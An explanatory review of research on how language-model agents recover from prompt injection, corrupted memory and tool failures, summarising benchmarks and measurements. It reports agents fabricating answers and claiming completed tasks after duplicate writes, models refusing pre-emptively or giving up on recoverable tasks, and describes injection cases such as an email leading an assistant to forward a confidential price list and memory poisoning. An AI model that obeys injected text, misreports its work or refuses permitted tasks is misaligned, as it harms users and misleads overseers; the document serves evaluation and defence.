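# How language-model agents recover from prompt injection, corrupted memory and tool errors

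## What does it mean for an agent to recover?

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act through tools as well as write text. People use such agents to edit code, handle email, make bookings and search the web. Partway through a task, an email may contain an instruction from a stranger, a stored note may be false, or a booking service may time out or return yesterday's data. Recovery is the agent's return to the task its user gave it after such a problem has affected its work. Engineers have long measured recovery in servers and networks, but the study of recovery in agents is new, and researchers still use the word to mean several different things.

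### The agent loop and where its state lives

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a text from standing instructions, tool descriptions, some facts about the machine, and the user's request. Given this text, the model outputs either a final answer to the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text, and gives the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer. A single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

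A model's context is the text it receives at one step. The harness is the software around the model that builds the context, runs the tools and stores the agent's state. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) points out that the model retains nothing between steps except what the harness puts back into its context. The paper concludes that error recovery is a property of the harness, not the model. This is slightly overstated, since the model still has to propose the corrective step, but the harness clearly matters. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. A measurement of recovery therefore applies to the model and harness together.

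An agent's state is held in four places. The context holds the conversation and tool results. When it grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, and a mistake in that version can remain after the text it came from is gone. Memory is text or settings, such as notes and user preferences, that the harness stores outside the context and brings back in later steps or sessions. Harness settings determine which tools the agent has, what permissions it holds and which standing instructions it receives. The fourth place is the outside world, which includes files, calendars, sent messages and bank balances. The operator can usually rewrite the context, memory and settings at will, but changes to the outside world can be undone only if some available operation reverses them.

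Prompt injection, corrupted memory and tool errors reach this state by different routes. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It usually enters the context inside a tool result, such as a web page or an email. Language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell them apart. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a report to some address. That sentence is content if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate command if the user told the agent to follow the document.

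Corrupted memory often results from an injection. Chang and colleagues distinguish injections that ask for a single action from those that try to change what the agent retains, including its memories, preferences, skills and configuration. Once the agent has saved a malicious rule, deleting the email that contained it may not help, because the rule can return to the context as trusted guidance. An agent can also corrupt its own memory by storing a wrong conclusion.

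Tool errors can also occur without an attacker. *Bench2Robust* (2026) lists timeouts, rate limits, invalid credentials and responses that look valid but contain stale, partial or incorrect data. Some of these errors disappear on a second try, while others persist. The difficult ones are silent failures, in which the result has the expected form but is wrong and carries no error message. Many of the problems are ordinary software faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and traced 28.0% to mismatched data formats and 21.9% to changes in other software that the projects relied on.

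### Resistance, detection, recovery and repair

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a meeting with a supplier. The assistant searches the inbox for the times the supplier proposed, and one of the emails it opens contains an injected instruction to forward a confidential price list to an outside address.

If the assistant takes the times from the email, ignores the instruction and books the meeting, it has shown resistance. The disturbance had no effect, so there is nothing to recover from.

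Now suppose the assistant forwards the price list. This is drift, a departure from every acceptable way of doing the task. Detection happens when the agent, the harness or a person registers that something is wrong, perhaps because a monitor flags an attachment nobody asked for. The assistant recovers the task when it goes back to the calendar and books the meeting. But the price list is still in a stranger's inbox, and dealing with that is repair of the outside world. Forwarding the list was an irreversible write, a change that none of the agent's available operations can undo. If the injection had made the assistant create a bogus calendar entry instead, the assistant could have deleted it.

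Any of these can occur without the others. An assistant that notices the injection, stops and apologises has detected the problem but has not booked the meeting. An assistant that forwards the list and then carries on with the booking has returned to its task without noticing anything, as the attacker may have intended. Chang and colleagues call such attacks task-preserving. A finished task is therefore poor evidence that nothing else happened. In one demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant completed the summary the user had requested, and the user's next reply then caused it to store a malicious instruction in memory.

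The difference between recovery and repair is clearest with physical objects. In one set of simulated household runs in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the agent returned to its legitimate task after every injection, so it would score perfectly on a measure of return alone. But it completed exactly two thirds of the task in all five runs. It could place the plate and the bowl but not the mug, because the injected action had made the mug permanently unusable.

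### How researchers measure recovery

Most work on injection starts from two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports both for a test environment with simulated email, calendars, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Its version of utility under attack is stricter because the run must also have no adversarial side effects.

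An agent can have a low attack success rate and still leave much of its work unfinished. This table uses invented numbers to compare an agent with and without a guard that halts the run whenever a text looks suspicious.

| Outcome of 100 attacked runs (invented) | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, attack failed | 62 | 34 |
| Task completed, attack succeeded | 8 | 1 |
| Task unfinished, attack succeeded | 12 | 1 |
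| Task unfinished, attack failed | 18 | 64 |

The guard cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, but utility under attack falls from 70% to 35% (or from 62% to 34% on the stricter definition). In 64 runs, neither the attack nor the user's task succeeds.

Real guards can also block attacks while preventing the agent from completing legitimate tasks. In *CT0* (2026), a guard on AgentDojo tasks reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced the tasks completed with no attack present from 23 to 13 out of 32. Refusals by the model itself similarly reduce task completion. *Conartist* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 41.67% of user tasks overall and none under the more explicit methods of attack, because it refused pre-emptively.

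Neither number isolates recovery, because both mix runs that resisted the disturbance with runs that recovered from it. A recovery rate should count only runs in which the disturbance reached the agent, and ideally only those in which it took effect. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of runs encountering a planted tool fault in which the agent carried out a valid response. Valid responses include retrying after a temporary fault, switching to another tool, and giving up when the task has become impossible, so an agent can recover in this sense without finishing the task.

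The recovery rate depends on which tasks are in the denominator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes one that divides the number of tasks with a successful self-recovery by the number of all multi-step tasks, whereas Zhu and colleagues count only tasks that hit an error. In a hypothetical set of 100 multi-step tasks, if 20 hit an error and the agent recovers in 15 of those, its recovery rate is 75% by Zhu and colleagues' measure and 15% by the compendium's. An agent that never made an error would score zero on the compendium's metric.

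Recovery can be judged by comparing final states, which avoids having to judge each step. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) runs the same model on the same task with and without a tool fault, then compares the simulated environment at the end. The faulted run counts as recovered only if every recorded field matches. Because each model is compared with itself, a model too weak for the task is not mistaken for one that fails to recover. But agents' behavior varies randomly between runs. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, with individual models ranging from 41.7% to 84.4%. So if 60% of faulted runs match, the fault has probably done little, and it would be wrong to blame it for the other 40%. The comparison also misses errors that do not change the environment, as when an agent reads a wrong price and repeats it to the user.

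Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, allow for partial recovery. They measure how far a disturbance moved the agent from a reference state, and how far away it still is after *k* corrections. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

*R*ₖ = max(0, 1 − distance after *k* corrections / distance after the disturbance).

A score of 1 means a full return, and 0.5 means that half the distance remains. If we use the agent's answers to test questions to calculate the distance, a high score reflects only how the agent describes its state and doesn't account for the forwarded price list. All such measures require someone to decide first which states are acceptable. Formal theories of recovery do this explicitly by defining a set of legitimate states in advance.

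Researchers measure time to recovery from different starting points. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) counts from the first step that departs from the expected course to the first step back within acceptable execution. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) counts from the tool failure to the resumption of correct execution. *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts the engineering measure of mean time to recovery and divides it into time to detect, decide and execute. Yet its formal definition starts timing when the system detects the fault, so the average leaves out the time before detection and any fault that goes undetected. If the assistant forwards the price list at step 4, notices at step 9 and is back at the calendar by step 11, recovery took seven steps from the departure and two from detection.

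Speed can also mislead because a recovery time means little without the recovery rate. The paper on tool routing describes a system with pre-written fallbacks that recovered in about 10 milliseconds from single failures its designers had anticipated. When several unanticipated failures happened at once, the system ran to the end but skipped steps without reporting it.

### Why recovery needs its own study

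Recovery is worth measuring alongside resistance because prevention sometimes fails. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on at most 4% of the tasks. When the attacker could revise the injection over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and at least 78% against each of the other five. Sixty-four attempts is a generous allowance, and attacks that had to change something in the application succeeded less often (7.90% against Sonnet 5). Even so, anyone whose agent reads text written by strangers should expect some injections to succeed.

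The other reason is the length of the task, which matters even without an attacker. If each step is correct with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the chance that all *N* steps are correct is *p*ᴺ. With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent repairs nine in ten errors before they do any harm. This has the same effect as cutting the error rate to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a lasting error over 100 steps falls to about 10%.

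Treating steps as independent is a simplification. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which uses the same formula, explicitly assumes constant accuracy, independent steps and no self-correction. Real models don't fully satisfy any of these assumptions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of workflow segments when each was tested separately. If segments were independent, it would succeed on about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it succeeded on 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which does not recheck every intermediate result in a chain, and part may be real competence.

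Dependence between errors can also make an agent's runs worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful null model but finds that actual runs tend to split, with some going fine and others going badly wrong. We would expect this pattern if an early error made later ones more likely.

Some direct evidence shows that errors often persist. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, planted plausible flaws, such as a false premise or altered data, in scientific problems of 3 to 13 turns and ran eight models on them. When the damage spread beyond the turn in which it first appeared, it later disappeared in 17.1% of cases and lasted to the end in the rest. These figures exclude damage that stayed within a single turn, so they describe only the more persistent cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites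 a similar pattern in 2,518 recorded runs, where the first error often lasted and the agents seldom noticed their mistakes. In that paper's simple model of a long run, survival depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and then recovers from it.

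## Do agents notice a failed tool and still finish the task?

Agents usually react when a tool returns an error message. They react much less often when a tool returns a wrong result in the expected format, and they frequently pass such results on to the user as fact. Researchers study this by fault injection, which means deliberately breaking one of an agent's tools during a task. The recovery rates they report range from about 5% to over 80%, mainly because they break the tools in different ways and define recovery differently.

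### Error messages and silent failures

Kraishan took 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark with simulated services such as a file system, a trading platform and travel booking. In a typical task, the user makes five requests in a row. In each run, software between the agent and the services broke one tool call with one of four faults. Three of the faults produced an error message because the call timed out, the tool had become unavailable, or the service rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it. With the fourth, the call succeeded but the agent received an altered result, such as a number 20% to 60% off or a list with an entry missing.

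The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which deliberates at length before it acts, and an ordinary instruct model from the same family. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. All are older than today's leading models, and Haiku is also small. Each model attempted every task twice under each fault and twice without one. The two Claude variants then repeated the whole set with an extra instruction in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920 trials. Kraishan analysed 1,694 of these and excluded the other 226, in which the planned fault never took effect, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

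A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result of a tool call as a problem. It read the result and what the agent said next, without knowing whether the run contained a fault. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both coded. By this measure, agents noticed 91.3% of the error messages and 58.8% of the altered results. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% may be general wariness.

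Rates differed by no more than a percentage point across the three kinds of error message, although an agent should retry after one, switch tools after another and rewrite the call after the third. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content a tool returns.

### Does the agent then finish the task?

Kraishan's recovery test compares the final state with that of a fault-free run by the same model, and two fault-free runs match only 63.3% of the time. That figure, not 100%, is therefore the baseline for the faulted runs. (The same variation complicates any formal guarantee of recovery.)

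| Fault | Agent noticed | Run recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | – |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Altered result | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, even though agents noticed it as often as they noticed the other errors. Kraishan attributes the drop to a lost capability that retrying cannot restore. The figure for altered results is less reassuring than it looks because this measure misses wrong values that the agent merely repeats to the user.

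Across all faults, agents recovered in 55.6% of runs where they noticed the problem and 55.7% of runs where they did not. This comparison is misleading because altered results were the hardest fault to notice but among the least damaging to the final state. Among runs with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the problem. When Kraishan also accounted for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29 and was no longer statistically significant, possibly because some models are better at both noticing faults and recovering from them.

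Agents went on to call the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They repeated an identical call at least three times in a row in under 2% of trials, so they were rarely stuck in a literal loop. Kraishan stopped every run at 15 tool calls. Across all runs, 27% reached that limit, compared with 23.2% of runs with no fault, so some agents might have recovered with a higher limit.

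Variation between runs is also a reason to score agents on repeated attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that operators need to know whether an agent succeeds consistently, which a single attempt per task cannot show. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) counts a task as completed only if the agent succeeds in every one of several attempts.

Gupta also injected faults, on 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, 2024 models that are far weaker than today's. A simple agent loop recovered from 38 of the 47 errors it met (80.9%), and a loop in which the agent also wrote reflections on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few errors, the gap could easily be chance. Gupta found that rate limits, which block an agent that calls a service too often, do the most harm. That could also easily be chance, since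 agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. The larger drop that Gupta reports, from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the users' requests, not from broken tools. The recovery counts leave out silent failures and cover only explicit errors.

Zhu and colleagues tested silent failures directly in ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once with working tools and four more times with faults. A fault is either explicit (the tool returns an error message) or silent, and it either clears after the first call or persists. They tested nine models. Three of them, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were among the strongest available in the first half of 2026, but their makers have since released better ones. The other six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two are small (27 and 35 billion parameters).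 The table shows the share of tasks that four of the models completed with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, clears | Explicit, lasts | Silent, clears | Silent, lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 68.0% | 34.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

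Zhu and colleagues wanted silent failures that common sense would expose, such as a negative price, weather for the wrong city, or a confirmed booking with no booking number. In the "silent, clears" condition, a second call would have returned the right data, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded validly to only 5.1% of these faults.

These rates are far below Kraishan's 60.4% because ToolMaze corrupts values that later steps depend on, so an agent that accepts the bad value usually fails the task. The prompt may also have lowered the rates, since it told agents to complete every sub-task and never to substitute their own knowledge for a tool's result, and it did not mention that tools can fail. Zhu and colleagues' headline figure, a 37-point gap in recovery between explicit and silent failures, comes from runs with a different prompt that did warn agents about tool failures. The next section covers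 how much such warnings help.

Agents' success also depended on whether the broken tool had a substitute. When an explicit error persisted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 68% of the tasks that had a direct substitute. When there was no substitute, the correct response was to stop and report the problem, which the nine models did in only 1% to 9% of cases.

Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.85-percentage-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.88-point increase in recovery. However, six models from four developers are weak evidence of a trend.

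### Wrong results that agents pass on

When an agent admits that it failed, the user can try something else. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents instead report success they did not achieve. They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks that used a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault across 2,100 runs. A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counts as fabricated if it states a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reports that the data was unavailable or gives no result.

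| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The Llama models date from 2024, and none of the four is among today's leading models. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, a difference that recovery rate alone doesn't capture.

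The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them permission to read a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agent correctly added up the rows it received but did not ask whether any were missing, so "fabricated" is a harsh word for this mistake.

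Kaynar and colleagues then checked whether the content of the faulty result caused the fabrication. They broke the same tool at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. Some of that 16% may be mistakes the agents would have made anyway, but the 19-point difference between misleading data and an explicit refusal is due to the content.

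When the fault was lasting, agents that repeated a visibly failing call more often were less likely to fabricate an answer. They fabricated in 7.0% of runs with three or more repeats, compared with 20.7% of runs with at most one. But only 10.9% of the runs with three or more repeats ended in a correct answer.

Agents did poorly after permission errors (6.6% correct) partly because the test rules stopped them from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers after such errors rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as recovery by the usual measure, but an operator who had restricted the file on purpose would not want an agent to change its permissions.

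Agents also accept wrong results on questions they can answer without help. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models altered results from a web search, a summarising sub-agent and a code executor. When the alteration was plausible, the agents' final answers contained it in 68.0%, 40.1% and 35.5% of cases respectively. On questions that the model had answered correctly without a tool, where trusting the tool is harder to justify, the wrong result still replaced the right answer in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of cases.

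Most of the 14 models are small or mid-sized, but Yang and colleagues repeated the search test on four larger, more capable models that are no longer the newest (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6). These models adopted the plausible wrong answer about half the time, and in 33.3% to 40.0% of cases where they had the right answer beforehand.

Some agents notice that a tool result is wrong and still repeat it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer repeated a wrong arithmetic result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger, and it contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, respectively. Across all 14 models in the study, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong search or code result warned the user about it.

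The agents seem to give a result more weight because it came from a tool. In a comparison of six models, they adopted 40.2% of wrong outputs when the code executor returned them, but only 1.8% when the same outputs were presented as information from the user. The two conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the agent had access to the tool, so the source may not explain the whole difference.

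Real services can fail without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent 15 public research databases requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed search filter. Eleven answered at least one of these requests without returning an error. Some ignored the filter and counted every record, in the worst case returning a count 691 times too large.

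Dip and colleagues then built a simulated catalogue with similar faults and asked agents how many records met certain conditions. Seven open-weight models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of faulted runs. Three versions of GPT-5.6, among the newest models in any of these experiments, did so in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, even though it answered 98.6% of the questions correctly when there were no faults.

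Telling the agent about the problem did not reliably help. In one condition, a second model saw the results of a consistency check and flagged suspicious counts. The open-weight agents reported the flagged count anyway in 77.4% of those runs. Dip and colleagues then had the harness withhold any count that failed the check. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, but correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. In nearly all the remaining runs, the agent said it could not determine the count, which is much safer than giving a wrong number but still leaves the user without an answer.

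### Does more reasoning help?

Kraishan's paired comparison suggests that reasoning models are no safer than their instruct counterparts when tools fail. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the pattern comes from Qwen3, whose reasoning model noticed faults 16.6 points less often. Claude's deficit disappears under a different statistical analysis, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

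In other experiments, agents did better with reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning step by step before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for all four models. Yang and colleagues found that the thinking version of their larger Qwen model adopted plausible but wrong search results in 57.7% of cases, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version. For plausible but wrong results from the code executor, the rates were 19.2% and 37.9%.

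The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain part of the conflict. An agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counts as having missed it. Yang and colleagues' reasoning traces show that models often don't tell the user about such doubts, so a reasoning model could notice more than it reports. Kraishan's results agree with Kaynar and colleagues' on finishing the task. Reasoning made no clear difference to recovery in Kraishan's trials, and the share of correct answers in Kaynar and colleagues' runs was 45.6% with step-by-step reasoning and 45.5% without it.

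### When could the agent have known?

An agent can only ignore signs of trouble that it has seen, so not all of these results necessarily show agents ignoring evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a booking system that reports a successful flight change when it has changed nothing. One agent tells the user that the flight has changed before it checks the reservation, so it has not yet seen any evidence against that claim. Another makes the same false claim after checking the reservation and seeing the old flight.

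He et al. turn this into a condition on the order of events. Let *T*ₑ be the step by which the agent's context contains enough evidence to contradict the false result, and *T*ₛ the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. A run can show that an agent relied on a fault despite contrary evidence only if *T*ₑ < *T*ₛ. The evidence must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty result, concern the same item, and be sufficient given what the agent knows.

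He and colleagues include a test case only if the agent could have obtained such evidence in time through its ordinary tools. This makes the test fair, but the agent decides what to look up, so each run must still be checked to see whether the agent obtained the evidence.

They applied this to 120 cases in simulated retail and airline services, with 1,191 faulted runs. The models were two from DeepSeek (V4 Pro and a smaller Flash model), GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, all from 2026 but behind the current leaders. In the main analysis of the suppressed flight change, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. Only 17 of those 101 runs show agents acting against evidence they had already seen. In 27, agents saw contrary evidence only after they first used the false result, and in 57 they never saw it.

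DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false confirmation in all 30 of its runs, but it never checked, so it never saw the contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false confirmation in just one.

Whether agents checked the reservation depended partly on the interface. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back. The number of runs in which agents read it back fell from 61 to 18 of 115, and the number in which they relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

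The strongest evidence that agents trust tools too much comes from faults they could have recognised without looking anything up. In one, the booking system moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so it conflicted with the outbound flight shown in the same result. Agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs. In another, the system gave the wrong type of payment method next to an identifier that contradicted it, and agents relied on the wrong type in 89 of 150 runs.

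Among the earlier experiments, ToolMaze largely passes the same test, because its corrupted results are obviously absurd. Some of Kraishan's altered numbers may have contradicted nothing the agent had seen, so the 41% of altered results that agents missed probably overstates their carelessness. The partial tables in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment and the wrong counts in Dip and colleagues' catalogue also looked normal, and an agent would have had to make further queries to find the fault. Those results show that agents rarely check. Agents did worse in the runs where they reported a count that a checker had already flagged.

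He and colleagues also distinguish repair from prevention and revision. Prevention means the agent never relies on the false result, and revision means it later stops standing by that result. In the flight-change runs, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late no longer stood by the false claim at the end, while 14 of the 17 that had seen it before their first error still did. Neither figure measures repair, because an agent can withdraw its claim that the flight has changed and still leave the user booked on the old flight.

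## Do advice, retries and training improve recovery from tool errors?

Advice, retries and training can all help, but only when the response suits the kind of error. Advice has mostly helped weaker models, and in some tests it made agents give up on tasks they could have finished. Automatic retries get agents past brief outages, but they can charge a customer twice.

### Matching the response to the error

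Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, sort tool errors by what the agent should do next.

| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly overloaded | Repeat the same call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | A required field is empty | Correct the call and send it again |
| Unrecoverable | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
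| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the context |

An agent can safely read a calendar twice, but retrying a payment may do harm by sending it twice. The error message often doesn't show whether a retry is safe. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The service may never have acted on the request, it may have acted but the reply was lost, or it may still be working. The agent sees the same timeout in each case, so a blind retry may duplicate the action, and giving up may leave the work undone.

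In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured how often agents duplicate writes in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A ledger recorded every action that took effect, so a double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. When a write had gone through and only the reply was missing, six frontier models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and sent the request again before the first one took effect. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, which produces no error message.

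Checking cannot fully solve the problem of requests still in progress, as Li proves. Suppose a write times out, and the agent always completes the task within time *T* if the original request never executes. To do this, it must send the write again within that time. Now suppose the original request does execute, but after a delay

*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

where *λ* is how long a new record takes to become visible. Everything the agent sees before it resends is the same in both cases, so it resends in both, and in the second case the write happens twice.

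If the service guarantees a maximum delay, an agent can avoid this problem by waiting that long before checking. In tests with a fixed 90-second delay, a harness that waited two minutes completed 99% of tasks without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour reduced that to 84%, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of repeating the action. When Li made every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. The models and prompts stayed the same, so most of the improvement came from changing the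 tools.

Agents duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check them (13%, compared with 28% to 31% for other writes without keys). In those cases they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the answer. When they could check, they relied on a result that was sometimes out of date. Users would seldom learn of the mistake, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

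### Does advice help?

*AgentFaultBench* (Sachin Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps agents more than simply giving them another turn. (A different Gupta wrote *ReliabilityBench*.) The agents worked in an isolated installation of GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track problems as "issues". They had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so the tasks tested the agents' ability to carry out a procedure rather than to write.

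Each task ran without a fault and with each of five faults. Two were rate limits, one lasting one second and the other five seconds. The third was a forged verification result, and the fourth was a burst of server errors that rejected the first three writes. In the fifth, the agent lost a permission partway through, which made the task impossible to complete.

If an agent tried to finish while required work was outstanding, the harness could send it a message and allow one more turn. The neutral message invited the agent to continue. The guided message listed the unfinished steps, told the agent to respect retry times and permissions, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

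The experiment had 1,944 planned runs, a third of which used an older form of guidance. The table compares guided and neutral runs in matched pairs, with 216 pairs planned for each model. Success required the correct issue and report, all the required reading and checking, and a valid final reply.

| Model | Pairs with known results | Only guided agent succeeded | Only neutral agent succeeded | Difference in percentage points |
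|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 216 | 2 | 20 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 209 | 8 | 8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 188 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 |

These are old models, from 2024 and 2025. Missing results also leave the last two comparisons inconclusive. The difference across all planned pairs could be from −4.63 to +11.11 points, depending on how the missing GPT-4.1 runs would have ended.

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved rate limits. In each one, the agent received the guided message and still had its tools, but it called none of them and reported that rate limiting had left the task incomplete. The limit lasted at most five seconds, so the agent should have waited and tried again. It may have wrongly applied the last sentence of the advice, which suits an unrecoverable error, to a transient one.

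Gupta considers this explanation plausible but unproven. In a small follow-up on rate-limited tasks, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 9 of 12 runs with the original advice and 11 of 12 without the last sentence. It succeeded in all 12 both when the advice also named the tools to use and when it received the neutral message. These samples are too small to identify the cause. The main result is also less certain than the count of 20 losses to 2 wins suggests, because the nine tasks come from only three families of similar incidents. A test that treats each task as independent gives *p* = 0.016, while one that treats each family as a unit gives *p* = 0.25.

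GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, also did worse with advice. In a separate experiment, the neutral agent succeeded where the guided agent failed in 17 of 215 pairs, and the reverse never happened. Advice therefore changed the success rate by −7.91 percentage points. All 17 losses came from the bursts of server errors. These errors cleared after any three rejected writes, but the harness limited how often an agent could repeat the same write. In runs that Gupta examined with other models, some agents got through by alternating between the issue and the report, while others kept trying to create the issue until they hit the limit. Some of Sol's losses may therefore be due to the order in which it tried the writes.

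A revised policy did better. The harness handled some faults automatically, and the advice included information that the harness had but the agent lacked, such as the number of a newly created issue when the agent had seen only an error. With this advice, GPT-4o mini left GitLab in the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with a neutral message. Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 already completed every recoverable case with a known result under automatic recovery alone, so advice could barely improve their results.

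GPT-4o mini also improved on six new but related tasks, where its successes rose from 142 to 161 of 192 runs, though the result of one guided run is unknown. Removing the issue numbers from the advice made little difference (47 successes in 48 runs without them, 46 with). But the agent still received other information from the harness, so the experiment does not show whether the information or the wording helped.

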